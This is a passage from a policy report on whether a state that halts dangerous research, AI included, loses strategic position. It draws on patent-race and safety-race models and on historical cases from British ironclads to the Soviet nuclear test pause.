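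When laboratories move abroad, it matters most to a government that wants to delay the technology everywhere. It matters less to a government that only wants to keep dangerous experiments off its own territory, since the move achieves that. A government that wants its country to have no part in making the technology has to decide whether work by its citizens and firms abroad counts as taking part.

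### Buying pays for foreign research

Researchers and rivals can react to a halt whether or not the state adopts foreign inventions, but the market effect comes from adoption. When a state stops inventing but keeps buying, money that used to go to its own inventors goes to foreign ones. Suppose the state accounts for 30% of world research and 30% of world sales. If it now buys everything from abroad, foreign inventors' sales rise by 43%. If they raise their research spending in proportion, they replace all the research the state stopped, so the halt moves research abroad without reducing it.

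Medicines provide the best evidence that sales drive research. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found that American drug companies' research spending closely follows their profits, and that firms launch new drugs earlier where they expect higher prices. European firms held 24% of the North American drug market in 1999, so American patients were already helping to pay for European research. An American halt on drug research would probably increase European firms' share of that market.

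Economists measured a much weaker effect in most industries. Eaton and Kortum (1994) estimated that American inventors earned 98% of the revenue from their inventions at home, so foreign buyers gave them little reason to do more research. The figure comes from a time when most foreign markets were smaller, and it doesn't directly measure what foreign inventors would earn in an American market with no local competition. But it suggests that inventors don't automatically collect the full value of their inventions when other countries use them. If foreign inventors captured only a tenth of the halted state's market, they would add three points of research effort, and world effort would settle at 73% of its old level instead of 100%.

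How much adoption funds further research abroad depends on how the state obtains the technology. Buying it legally at full price funds the inventor's next project. Copying it without payment sends no money abroad, but costs more at home and may require the researchers the state has moved to other work. Price controls fall in between. Canadians pay less than Americans for American-designed drugs, so they contribute less to the research behind them. A government that wants to slow a technology abroad while adopting it at home should therefore pay foreign inventors as little as it can, though a seller with no competitors may not accept a low price.

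## When does a technical lag cost a state its strategic position?

So far, this report has measured the effects of a halt in litres of fuel, years of lag and percentages of the frontier, none of which is a measure of power. Suppose Southland breeds a strain that lets warships refuel from waste in any port. Northland, which has halted its research, adopts the strain two years later, and each navy needs three years to convert its ships. Southland then has the only converted fleet for two years. If the chance of a naval crisis is 5% a year, the chance of one in those two years is about 10%. If the new fuel raises Southland's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, the lag gives Northland a roughly 1% chance of losing a conflict it would otherwise have won.

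The result of this calculation can vary widely. If the two states' only quarrel is over a land border, the fuel doesn't affect either state's strategic position. If Southland takes five years to convert its ships and Northland still takes three, both fleets are ready at the same time and the lag doesn't weaken Northland's position. Northland can also counter the strain by building fuel depots instead of copying it. If it can build enough of them by the fourth year, Southland's advantage lasts one year and Northland's loss is halved.

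The lag can also be much more harmful. Southland may win concessions by threats alone, and a state that is always two years behind runs that risk with every important strain. Worse, Southland might use its two-year lead to blockade the ports through which Northland imports equipment for its ships. Northland might then never convert its fleet, and the two-year lag would do as much damage as a twenty-year one.

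A state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons can deter an invasion by another nuclear power even if it lags in most other weapons, such as ships or aircraft. The worst technology for it to lack is therefore one that threatens its nuclear force. *Military Technology Races* (Koubi, 1999) gives the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Had it succeeded, it might have greatly reduced the value of the Soviet nuclear arsenal and left the United States dominant.

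### When a small lead makes the rival give up

Economists have used patent races to study contests that reward only the first to finish. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines when a head start makes the other side quit. In its simplest model, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its accumulated research experience. The research is profitable for one firm alone, but not for two that both continue to the end. One firm starts slightly earlier and both gain experience at the same speed, so the early starter is the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a competitor. The follower can foresee that it will have to quit then, so it quits at once. Any head start is enough, even if the follower's chance of making the discovery is almost as good as the leader's.

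This changes if the follower can leapfrog the leader and become the favourite. It may do this by happening to complete one of several research stages first, or by catching up before the leader notices. Fudenberg and colleagues model the second possibility with firms that see each other's progress one period late. In each period a firm can take one step, or sprint, taking two steps at more than twice the cost. Suppose the patent they are racing for is worth 100, one step costs 8 and two cost 20. Near the end of the race, firms that are level both sprint. If the leader has one step left and the follower has two, the follower gives up 76% of the time and otherwise sprints. The leader can't be sure the follower will give up, so it sprints 60% of the time. A follower two or more steps behind always gives up.

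Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Who wins depends on how far each side is from the finish, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it does research. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, stresses that being "far enough ahead" therefore depends on more than distance. A state can be technically behind and still be the likely winner because it values the technology more.

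These two models by Harris and Vickers do not include chance. In models that do, followers tend to keep trying. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro also found in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987) that both firms speed up if the follower catches up. Koubi reached much the same result for weapons in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements* (1998), but in her 1999 model the laggard raises its effort after a breakthrough by the leader and eases off once it catches up.

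If the commercial pattern holds, the rival will speed up as it gets closer to a leader that has stopped research, so the leader will have less time than it would against a rival moving at a steady pace. If Koubi's later pattern holds, the rival may slow down once it draws level. Both patterns come from models rather than observations of what states do, and no state in these models stops because it fears the technology.

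### What a voluntary halt changes

In the patent races, the follower gives up because it expects the leader to continue. A leader that announces a halt removes that reason, so it may bring back rivals that had dropped out. Anyone arguing for a unilateral halt has to account for this risk, which is greatest where the leader was so far ahead that nobody was seriously competing.

Fudenberg and colleagues also assume that a firm that stops research can never rejoin the race, which makes a halt look worse than it is. They thought this assumption mattered little because a pause can only harm a firm's competitive position. But a state may accept that harm for the sake of safety and resume research later.

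A profit-seeking firm quits a race when it expects to lose money, but a government may continue one it will probably lose because it fears what the winner would do. Vickers describes an "asymmetrical race", in which one side only wants to stop the other from winning, and finds that this motive gives that side some strategic advantage. A state that wants nobody to have a technology has a similar motive. But the side in Vickers's model gains its advantage by being ready to race, so it is more like a state that threatens to resume research if its rival goes ahead than one that promises never to resume.

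Most of the models also cover only a single race for one prize, whereas states usually compete in a series of technologies. Vickers models a sequence of patent races and finds that one firm becomes increasingly dominant when competition in the product market is fierce, but that the lead can change hands when competition is milder. The analogy with states is loose, but it suggests that losing one race matters more when the rivalry is intense.

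### Overtaken for a time, or beaten

A state that pauses research can lose the lead and still be the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists. In Gan's example, the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower passes it in month 12. The follower then has nobody left to learn from, and by month 36 it has covered only about a fifth of the distance to such AI. The leader passes it again about two months after restarting and reaches the goal in month 39.6. On its own, the follower would get there around month 48.

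Gan does not work out what would make the restart fail, but the same equations give the answer for several cases:

| What changes | Leader would arrive | Follower would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 40 | Month 48 |
| The leader restarts twelve months late | Month 50 | Month 48 |
| The leader's compute stops growing during the pause | Month 54 | Month 48 |
| The follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's pace | Month 40 | Month 37 |
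| The follower's own research runs at 42% of the leader's pace | Month 40 | Month 31 |

The leader can restart almost ten months late and still win, but only if it keeps its stock of chips growing. It also has to judge its rival fairly accurately, because the restart fails once the follower's own research exceeds just under a quarter of the leader's pace. Losing specialists could also delay the restart.

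A government that can restart may decide not to. Elsewhere in the same paper, Gan weighs the benefits and drawbacks of restarting after a rival has broken an agreement to pause. In the main example, restarting recovers a half share of control over the technology. That share is worth 2, or 1.2 after allowing for a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race. Gan subtracts 0.6 for extra development and 0.2 for extra risk to everything else the country values, which still leaves restarting worthwhile. But if a race carries the 80% risk of catastrophe in Gan's full scenario, the government would rather keep waiting, and a rival that foresees this has no reason to fear a restart. About six months of safety research during the pause lowers the risk enough to make the threat of restarting credible again. A state that stops because it thinks a technology is catastrophic therefore has to make it safer during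 the halt, or its rival may conclude that it will never resume.

Even a successful restart comes too late if the rival can use its temporary lead, which lasts about 26 months in Gan's example. Gan's analysis of agreements counts being overtaken as a strategic loss, which Gan acknowledges is an assumption. The assumption fits a rival that can do something decisive with its better AI before either side reaches the final milestone. If only reaching that milestone first is decisive, the rival in Gan's example gains nothing by passing the leader.

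### Inventing first and adopting widely

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that breakthroughs are often the wrong measure of national power. His testimony to the US Senate, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), distinguishes a state's capacity to invent from its "diffusion capacity", its ability to spread inventions through its economy. Economic growth has been central to the rise and fall of great powers, and Ding thinks diffusion capacity is often the better guide to long-run growth.

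A state that is behind in a technology can still get much more out of it than its rival by using it more widely. Suppose Northland runs a strain that yields 120 litres a tank in 80% of its tanks, and Southland runs one that yields 130 litres in 40% of its tanks. If the remaining tanks produce nothing, Northland averages 96 litres a tank and Southland 52.

In his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding applies this argument to three industrial revolutions. He attributes Britain's early rise more to a broad base of mechanics who could use iron machinery in many trades than to its cotton inventions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States rose further because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through more of its industry. A century later, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips, but American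 firms in many sectors made better use of computers.

In his testimony, Ding also cited the Soviet Union, whose scientific strength observers overestimated because they looked at its inventions and not at how widely it used them. He saw a similar "diffusion deficit" in China. He split the 2020 Global Innovation Index into measures of invention and measures of diffusion. China's average rank was 13.8 for invention, close to America's 11.9, but 47.2 for diffusion, compared with America's 26.9. These ranks predate the recent wave of AI, and averaging ranks is a crude way to measure either capacity.

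Ding's theory supports halting research much better than it supports halting use. If broad adoption decides the outcome, a state that bans only the breeding of new strains may keep most of the source of growth it would lose by banning use of the microbe. But Ding says his argument has less bearing on military power, where states may be right to prioritize being first. He also accepts that the state that invents a technology has a head start in adopting it, and that foreign inventions are hard to absorb without the unwritten knowledge behind them.

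Three industrial revolutions are also a small sample for explaining the rise of great powers. The United States had an enormous home market and rich natural resources, and Japan's growth slowed after a financial crash that had little to do with computers. The more serious problem with applying these cases to a research halt is that the successful adopters were doing plenty of research themselves. Although the cases show that a state can rise without making every major invention, they aren't evidence that it can rise after stopping its own research in the field.

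### Technologies that speed up their own development

Some technologies help to produce their successors, as when AI systems do AI research. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe the view that a small American lead in AI could compound into a much larger one. Some proponents think it could end in a decisive strategic advantage, where a state can secure the outcomes it prefers through every form of power and keep that position indefinitely. If they are right, a state that has halted its research when a rival gains this advantage may have no chance to adopt the technology or restart its own work.

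Compounding widens the gap in capability, but it doesn't by itself increase the lag in time. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the leader needs 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses all human scientists. If that distance is 100 points and a follower repeats the leader's path six months later, the follower is about 6 points behind when the leader starts. When the leader finishes, the follower is 71 points behind, because the leader covers half of the distance in the last three months. The follower is still only six months late. The advantage becomes permanent only if the leader can use those months to hold the follower back, or if the follower lacks the resources to repeat the path.

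Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible. To gain one, the leader would have to reduce the harm it expects from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, below a level it considers disastrous. That would require many difficult technical conditions to hold at once, and they cite Coates, who considers this unlikely. Rivals might also expect to catch up later or to find strength outside AI.

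Fear of such an advantage may be dangerous even if the advantage is impossible. A government that believes the leading state will soon be able to threaten its country's survival may attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. Analysts disagree widely about how likely this is. To the extent that the danger is real, a visible halt could make the leading state safer by removing the reason for an attack, but the rival's continued research would then give the leading state the same reason to fear its rival.

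### How decisiveness changes the price of restraint

Formal models of dangerous technology races make it possible to say what a slightly worse performance costs. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model two states that compete to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that it avoids disaster if it wins. Safety reduces performance, k, so k = x − s, where x is research capability. State i beats state j with probability

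e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ))

Here m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is zero, luck determines the winner, and if m is very large, the better performer almost always wins. If the winner avoids disaster, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η measures enmity between the states. If there is a disaster, both get zero.

Take two equally capable states with an enmity of 0.5. The rival chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the other state can either match it or restrain itself by choosing 0.9:

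| Decisiveness (m) | Restrained state's chance of winning | Its expected value | Expected value if it matches the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 18% | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 10 | Under 1% | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The restrained state gives up the same amount of performance in every row. That sacrifice is worthwhile when the race is mostly luck, but a mistake when a small lead decides it. Emery-Xu and colleagues solve for what both states would choose and find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead matters more, because both states cut safety to win.

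A complete halt can give a better result than partial restraint. If one state leaves the race and the other knows it, the other has no competitor to beat and can take full safety precautions. The halted state then gets 1 − η, or 0.5, compared with 0.30 from matching its rival. With these numbers, halting is worse only if enmity is above 0.75. This calculation favors halting because it assumes that the rival reduces safety only to beat the other state. A rival with several competing firms may keep rushing after every foreign competitor has stopped.

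In 2016, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied an earlier version of this race, in which the best performer always wins, and found that the danger rises as competitors learn more about one another's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck and find that open information raises the danger only when decisiveness is high. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety sharply. A leader that wants to slow down therefore has some reason to let rivals see a large lead, but much less reason to reveal a narrow one.

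Decisiveness also depends on how well people understand the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works, and high when they are improving on an existing version. By this reasoning, restraint harms a state's strategic position least while nobody knows how to build the technology, and harms it more once the method is clear.

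## What happened when states stopped weapons research and rivals continued?

A government that uses a model of a technology race still has to guess how fast its rival will move, how soon it could copy the rival's results and how much a lag would harm it. A few states have learned the answers by stopping research while their rivals continued. This section compares the five most commonly cited cases by what the state stopped, what its rivals did, how fast it could adopt their work and what position it lost.

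### Britain and the ironclad

For much of the nineteenth century, the Royal Navy let other navies try new kinds of warship first. If one worked, Britain copied it and built more than anyone else could. *The Great Race* (Breemer, 2011) quotes the best-known statement of this policy, an 1858 memorandum by Sir Baldwin Walker, who was in charge of warship design. Walker argued that a country with so large a navy had no interest in a major change that would require a new class of expensive ships, and should wait until a foreign power built something the existing fleet couldn't cope with. France had now done so, he wrote, by starting on fast frigates with sides of thick metal plate, and Britain had to follow "without a moment's delay".

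France ordered Gloire, the first seagoing ironclad, on 4 March 1858. Britain had its own design for an ironclad frigate by that month, but the government did not want to begin an arms race and did not order its reply, HMS Warrior, until 11 May 1859. Each ship took about 29 months from order to service, so Warrior was ready in October 1861, 14 months after Gloire, and the whole lag came from Britain's later order. The ship dates are from Lambert's *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*.

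Britain held back from building but continued its research. Both navies had built armoured floating batteries during the Crimean War, and afterwards the British kept testing armour by firing at it. A letter in The Times compares two sets of these trials. The side of the battery Trusty, built five years earlier to withstand such fire, had held up well. Plates on three wooden ships nearly fifty years old had done badly, which the writer blamed on the old timber behind them. The government also had excellent information from France, including detailed drawings of the new ships, because Napoleon III wanted to impress Britain with his fleet and made no effort to hide it. Few states that later copied a rival's weapons had such easy access to the designs. Britain also made more than four times as much pig iron as France.

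Even so, Britain was vulnerable for a time. In February 1861 the admirals on the Admiralty's board warned that France might command the Channel by the spring of 1862. By a count of the ships in Lambert's lists, France had six seagoing ironclads in service at the end of August 1862 and Britain had two. Britain pulled ahead in February 1864, by seven to six, partly by putting armour on wooden battleships that were already half built. The first conversion, Royal Oak, was ready in May 1863, almost two years before any of the French ships it was meant to counter.

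Lambert concludes that Britain had recovered undisputed superiority by 1864. This is too strong on numbers alone, since the same lists show France ahead again at the end of 1865, by eleven to nine, and Britain didn't regain the lead until the autumn of 1866. His case has to rest on quality, because British armour plate was at least a quarter stronger than French plate, the newest British gun could pierce any French ship, and by the end of 1863 the guns on the French ships were useless against armour. Waiting had helped Britain achieve this quality, because it put much of its money into ships and guns it had already tested.

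Lord Palmerston, the prime minister from June 1859, had to be careful over Italian unification that year because the navy was relatively weak. In 1860 the French ambassador threatened to destroy Britain's dockyards if it didn't support France over what is now Romania. By 1863 Britain was following its own policy in Europe again. The delay over ironclads can't be the whole reason for Britain's weakness in 1859, because Gloire was not yet in service and France had almost matched Britain in wooden steam battleships, where Britain hadn't held back at all.

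France never used its advantage. Lambert credits Palmerston, who called Napoleon's bluff by paying for forts around the dockyards and keeping up the wooden fleet. But the forts were still largely unfinished when Palmerston died in 1865, so in 1862 they were mostly a sign of resolve. *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making* also describes Napoleon as wanting British support and having little to gain from a war. *Policy Pitfalls of Great Britain's Early Ironclads* quotes the historian Paul Kennedy as saying that British policy succeeded as much because European nations were disinclined to fight as because of British naval supremacy. A more aggressive rival might have used the same gap to do Britain much more harm.

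The Royal Navy continued to follow its rivals' advances, sometimes after much longer delays. In 1865, after a series of accidents, it went back from guns loaded at the breech, or rear, to guns loaded through the muzzle. By the mid-1870s the new French and German guns were clearly better, and according to Breemer, Britain eventually adopted the French method of closing the breech. British yards also started using steel for large armoured ships seven years after France did, partly because British steel was of uneven quality. In 1874 the navy's chief constructor visited a French steelworks to learn how to make it properly. These delays did Britain no visible harm, though they were longer than the one that had alarmed the admirals in 1861. Prussia had defeated France in 1870, and nobody responsible in London now expected a war with the French navy.

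### Japan and the gun

The Japanese case is the most famous of the five and the least sound. Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese then abandoned them. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of his account, Japanese weapons were arguably ahead of Europe's by 1575, but after 1637 the country gave up guns for over 200 years, until an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived. Perrin took this as evidence that a society can choose to reverse the progress of weapons. Some early readers enjoyed the story but did not accept its lesson. Watt (1979), in *a giant step back*, could not see how the story proved Perrin's further claim that an economy without growth is compatible with prosperity and civilisation.

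Historians of Japan also reject Perrin's account. Enomoto (2018) summarizes their evidence in English in *Giving Up the Gun*, an article that borrows Perrin's title. The shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan from 1603, regulated who could carry weapons in public. These rules mainly covered swords and served mainly to distinguish warriors from everyone else. The shogunate did not remove guns from the country. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and warriors had 200. Surveys of part of the Kumamoto domain found 1,630 guns among peasants in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, when, in Perrin's account, the number was collapsing. Villagers used the guns to hunt and to protect their crops from animals. After the uprising of 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from surviving rebels, but his successor returned them in 1639. Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of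 Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, also argues against Perrin.

According to a Nippon Foundation page more favorable to Perrin, Japanese specialists dismissed him over a few minor factual errors. But whether the Japanese gave up guns is central to his book, *Giving Up the Gun*.

Perrin's critics have mostly counted guns, but a country can own plenty of guns without improving them. The claim that Japan stopped improving its guns holds up better. European armies had replaced the matchlock, a gun fired with a burning cord, by about 1700, and by the 1850s they were moving to rifles. Japanese smiths were still making mostly matchlocks. The shogunate had no gun research programme to halt. Japan fought no major war for more than two centuries after 1638, so nobody had much reason to order a better weapon. Japan's early seventeenth-century restrictions on large ships came closer to a ban on a technology.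 The shogunate lifted them in 1853, within months of Perry's first visit.

Some knowledge had reached Japan during the long peace through Dutch traders at Nagasaki. In 1841 Takashima Shūhan, an official from that city, demonstrated Western guns and drill near the capital. The Saga domain began building a furnace from a Dutch manual in 1850 and was soon casting iron cannon in it, so Japan had begun copying Western weapons before Perry arrived.

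How long Japan then took to catch up depends on how catching up is measured. Buying weapons was quickest. In 1865, twelve years after Perry's arrival, the Chōshū domain bought about 7,000 foreign rifles through a Scottish merchant in Nagasaki. The army adopted a modern rifle of Japanese design in 1880, after 27 years. A Japanese yard launched the first home-built battleship in 1906, after 53 years, and the ship still needed many foreign parts. By then Japan had defeated China and Russia, largely with ships built abroad. Friendly suppliers therefore let Japan recover its strategic position decades before its industry caught up.

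Japan lost a lot in the meantime. Under treaties of 1858, foreigners in Japan answered to their own consuls' courts, and Japan could no longer set its own tariffs. These courts lasted until 1899, and Japan regained full control of its tariffs only in 1911. British ships bombarded Kagoshima in 1863, and a fleet from four countries destroyed Chōshū's coastal guns the next year. The shogunate's failure to keep foreigners out was one of many reasons it fell in 1868. The new government then had to replace a hereditary warrior class with conscripts and put down a serious rebellion by former warriors. Horowitz's theory of adoption predicts this kind of organisational disruption.

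The neglect of guns does not explain all of this. Perry's advantage lay in steamships and heavy naval artillery, backed by an industrial economy, and better muskets would not have kept him out. Nobody claims that China gave up the gun, yet it was also far behind by the time Britain defeated it in the war of 1839–42, and it had to accept similar treaties. Japan's experience is good evidence that a state can fall far behind without noticing if it has no rival nearby to measure itself against, but it is very weak evidence about the effects of a deliberate halt.

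### Germany and short-wave radar

In 1940 Germany's leaders, expecting a short war, ordered the armed forces and their suppliers to stop or postpone development that was unlikely to produce usable equipment within about a year. They wanted to save engineers and materials. Germany applied the order unevenly, but long-term work on radar suffered.

Radar finds objects by sending out radio pulses and timing the echoes. With shorter waves, an aerial small enough to fit in an aircraft can produce a narrow beam. Most German sets used waves of half a metre or more. In February 1940 the physicists John Randall and Harry Boot built the cavity magnetron in Birmingham, which produced powerful waves of about ten centimetres. Britain shared it with the United States that September, and from 1941 British escort ships carried centimetre-wave radar to find submarines.

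German scientists knew of the idea, and one of them, Hans Hollmann, had applied for a patent on a magnetron with several cavities in 1935. But engineers at Telefunken, the leading German radar firm, doubted that centimetre waves would be much use, and by some accounts the firm closed down most of its remaining work on them late in 1942. It's therefore hard to say how much of the lag the order caused. Germany might have neglected centimetre waves even without the order, because the people best placed to object thought them unpromising.

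Germany learned of its mistake when a British bomber carrying a new ground-mapping radar crashed near Rotterdam on the night of 2 February 1943, a few days after the first raid to use the radar. British escort ships had been using centimetre waves for nearly two years by then, but German intelligence had failed to recognise them. This looks very like the failure to notice new developments that Cohen and Levinthal expect of a firm that has stopped investing in a field.

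Telefunken took the set to Berlin and began to rebuild it. A British raid destroyed it at the start of March, but the Germans recovered another from a bomber that crashed the same night. Germany set up a working group and brought scientists back from the armed forces. By the autumn of 1943, about eight months after finding the first set, it was fitting aircraft and submarines with receivers that could detect the British sets. Germany took much longer to build its own centimetre-wave radar. A set for night fighters reached the front only in the spring of 1945, in tiny numbers.

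The German copy took a little over two years. British night fighters were flying with a first small batch of centimetre-wave sets by the spring of 1942, also about two years after the magnetron first ran. So having a working example to take apart saved Germany little or no time, much as the Soviet Union took longer than the United States to build its first atomic bomb. Bombing and shortages slowed the German engineers, and the British had been in a great hurry. But the detector took a third as long as the radar, so countering the invention was much faster than reproducing it.

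Of the five cases, this one shows the clearest military harm. In the spring of 1943 Allied aircraft began to use centimetre-wave radar to find German submarines, whose warning receivers couldn't detect it. Germany lost 41 submarines in May, and on the 24th Admiral Dönitz withdrew the rest from the main North Atlantic convoy routes. The Allies had also gained more escorts, long-range aircraft, small carriers and decoded German signals, and historians disagree about how much radar contributed compared with these. Germany would very probably have lost the war even with equal radar. But its radar lag of two or three years came while the two sides were fighting over the Atlantic, whereas Britain's much longer lags in guns and steel came in peacetime, and Britain survived them.

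### The American renunciation of biological weapons

President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons, and three months later he added toxins. The government unconditionally ended offensive research and production and destroyed its stocks by 1973. A treaty banning the weapons, sponsored by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975.

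Nixon's directive allowed defensive research to continue, including work on offensive questions where defence required it. American biologists in general also kept doing research and publishing their results. Of the five cases, this is still the closest to a research halt that a government chose because it wanted less of the weapon.

The reasons were mostly strategic. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons were unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried, as Joy later did, that others would copy American work. Jonathan Tucker's history of the decision, *A Farewell to Germs*, adds that Nixon wanted credit for an arms control measure during the Vietnam War. The government had therefore already concluded that it would lose little if the Soviet Union continued alone.

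The Soviet Union, which had run a biological weapons programme since the 1920s, continued it on a scale US officials had not imagined. Around 1973, after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, it set up a large new organisation called Biopreparat behind a civilian front. Later estimates put the whole programme at about 60,000 people at its height. Soviet scientists could keep learning from Western journals, because the United States had stopped making biological weapons but had continued research in biology.

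The American example evidently didn't persuade Moscow to stop, and some Soviet officials seem never to have believed that the United States had stopped. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that the United States added to their disbelief. American double agents had been feeding Moscow false reports that a secret biological programme continued, in an operation meant to waste Soviet effort.

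The United States took a long time to learn the extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 an accident at a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The US government voiced its suspicions the following year, but the Soviet government blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists believed it. The size of the programme became clear only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The United States had been behind for most of two decades without knowing by how much. It never tried to catch up, so the case doesn't show how quickly it could have done so.

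There's no sign that the United States lost any power as a result. Nobody has found a crisis in which Soviet leaders got their way because of these weapons, and it's hard to see how they could have, because a state can't threaten others with a weapon it denies having. American nuclear forces would also have deterred an attack, as they deterred others, and such deterrence is one of the conditions under which a lag matters little.

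The American halt did not remove the danger. In a war, Americans would have faced weapons that their government had underestimated, and the Soviet programme killed people even in peacetime, in the Sverdlovsk accident. If the aim was to keep the Soviet Union from having the weapon, the halt failed. It may have worked better on countries with no programme of their own, which then had no American research to copy and could sign a treaty. That effect can't be measured, because nobody can count the programmes that other governments didn't start.

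### The Soviet pause in nuclear testing

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. The halt was initially due to last until the end of the year, but he extended it several times. The Reagan administration declined, saying that it needed tests to keep American weapons reliable, that it couldn't verify a ban, and that the Soviet Union had just completed a busy round of testing. The United States carried out more than twenty tests during the pause. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, after nearly nineteen months.

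The Soviet Union paused only its nuclear test explosions. Its laboratories went on designing warheads, its factories went on making them, and missile tests continued. By common Western estimates, the Soviet stockpile peaked at about 40,000 warheads in 1986, the only full calendar year of the pause. Soviet designers couldn't test new warheads during the pause, and they could learn little they could use from the American tests, because seismographs can show roughly how large an underground explosion was but not what its designers learned from it.

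The Soviet pause in nuclear testing didn't matter, because restarting was easy. The Soviet Union had kept its sites and crews ready, and it carried out 23 tests in the ten months after it resumed, compared with 27 in all of 1984. The American tests during the pause produced nothing that changed the balance. Some of them supported work on an X-ray laser for shooting down missiles, which never became a weapon. Each side had tens of thousands of warheads, so a year and a half of better data was worth very little.

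Gorbachev failed to persuade the United States to join the halt, though he came closer than the outcome suggests. In the summer of 1986 a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismographs near the main Soviet test site by agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which weakened the argument that nobody could verify a ban. That August the House of Representatives voted to suspend all but the smallest American tests for a year if the Soviet Union held back too. Congress dropped the measure in October, before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik. A state that gives up almost nothing by halting can still put pressure on a rival's domestic politics, at least where the rival has an elected legislature.

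### What five cases can support

| Case | What stopped | What rivals did | How fast the state adopted | Position lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, to 1859 | Building seagoing ironclads; trials continued | France ordered four | First ship 14 months after France's | Some freedom of action in Europe, soon regained |
| Japan, to 1853 | No formal halt; guns stopped improving | Western states developed rifles and steam warships | 12 years to buy rifles in quantity, 27 to adopt its own, 53 to launch a battleship | Control of tariffs and jurisdiction over foreigners, for decades |
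| Germany, 1940–43 | Much long-term development, including short-wave radar | Britain and the United States put it into service | About 8 months for a detector, over 2 years for a radar | Part of the defeat in the Atlantic |
| United States, from 1969 | Offensive biological weapons research and production | The Soviet Union expanded in secret | Did not try | None visible |
| Soviet Union, 1985–87 | Nuclear explosions; design continued | The United States went on testing | Little to adopt; resumed at its old pace | None visible |

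The length of a lag does not reliably predict how much a state loses. The United States was behind in biological weapons for far longer than Germany was in radar, yet it seems to have lost nothing. Germany was at war, and nothing its engineers built later could bring back the submarines it lost in May 1943. The two states that lost nothing visible both had large nuclear arsenals. That fits the view that a lag is harmless when a state can defend itself in some other way, but Britain in 1862 had only a wooden fleet, some unfinished forts and a cautious rival.

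Five cases can't establish much more than this. If half of all halts by nuclear powers ended badly, two halts would still both turn out well a quarter of the time, so the American and Soviet cases hardly rule out even that level of risk. The effect of each halt is also uncertain, because nobody can rerun the Atlantic campaign with better German radar or the opening of Japan with better Japanese guns.

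The list is not a random sample either. People remember Perrin's samurai because the story is striking, and they remember the radar set from Rotterdam because somebody found it in a wreck. Historians have little reason to write about a ministry that quietly dropped a line of research and never missed it. Other halts may have done damage that historians have blamed on bad generals or a weak economy. The first gap makes stopping research look more harmful than it was, the second makes it look less harmful, and there's no way to know which effect is larger.

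Almost none of the five cases was a pure research halt. Britain kept testing armour, the Soviet Union kept designing warheads, and Japan had no research to halt. Germany stopped to save money and engineers, so it had no plan for following the field or restarting research. A government that stopped because it feared a technology would presumably prepare better, so the German case may overstate the risk to such a government.

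The most serious bias in these cases probably makes stopping look safer than it is. Each government that chose to stop believed that stopping would do it little harm. The Admiralty trusted British shipyards to catch up, and Germany expected to win before long-term research could matter. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons had little military value, and Gorbachev already had all the warheads he could use. Only the Germans were badly wrong. None of these governments gave up work on a weapon that it expected to decide the contest, so the cases provide very little evidence about what would happen to one that did.

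## What happened when states restricted civilian research?

Weapons programmes are mostly secret, so historians have to guess at much of what a halt did to them. Civilian research leaves papers, patents and records of field trials that anyone can count. Sometimes no government restricted a similar field, and its progress gives a rough idea of what would have happened without the restrictions.

### American limits on stem cell funding

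Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. They are controversial because scientists destroy an embryo a few days old to obtain them. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would fund research only on cell lines (stocks of cells grown from a single embryo) that already existed. Mouse cells had contaminated most of those lines, which made them poor candidates for treatments. Scientists could still work on new lines with private or state money if they kept that work physically separate from anything federally funded. President Barack Obama lifted the limits in March 2009.

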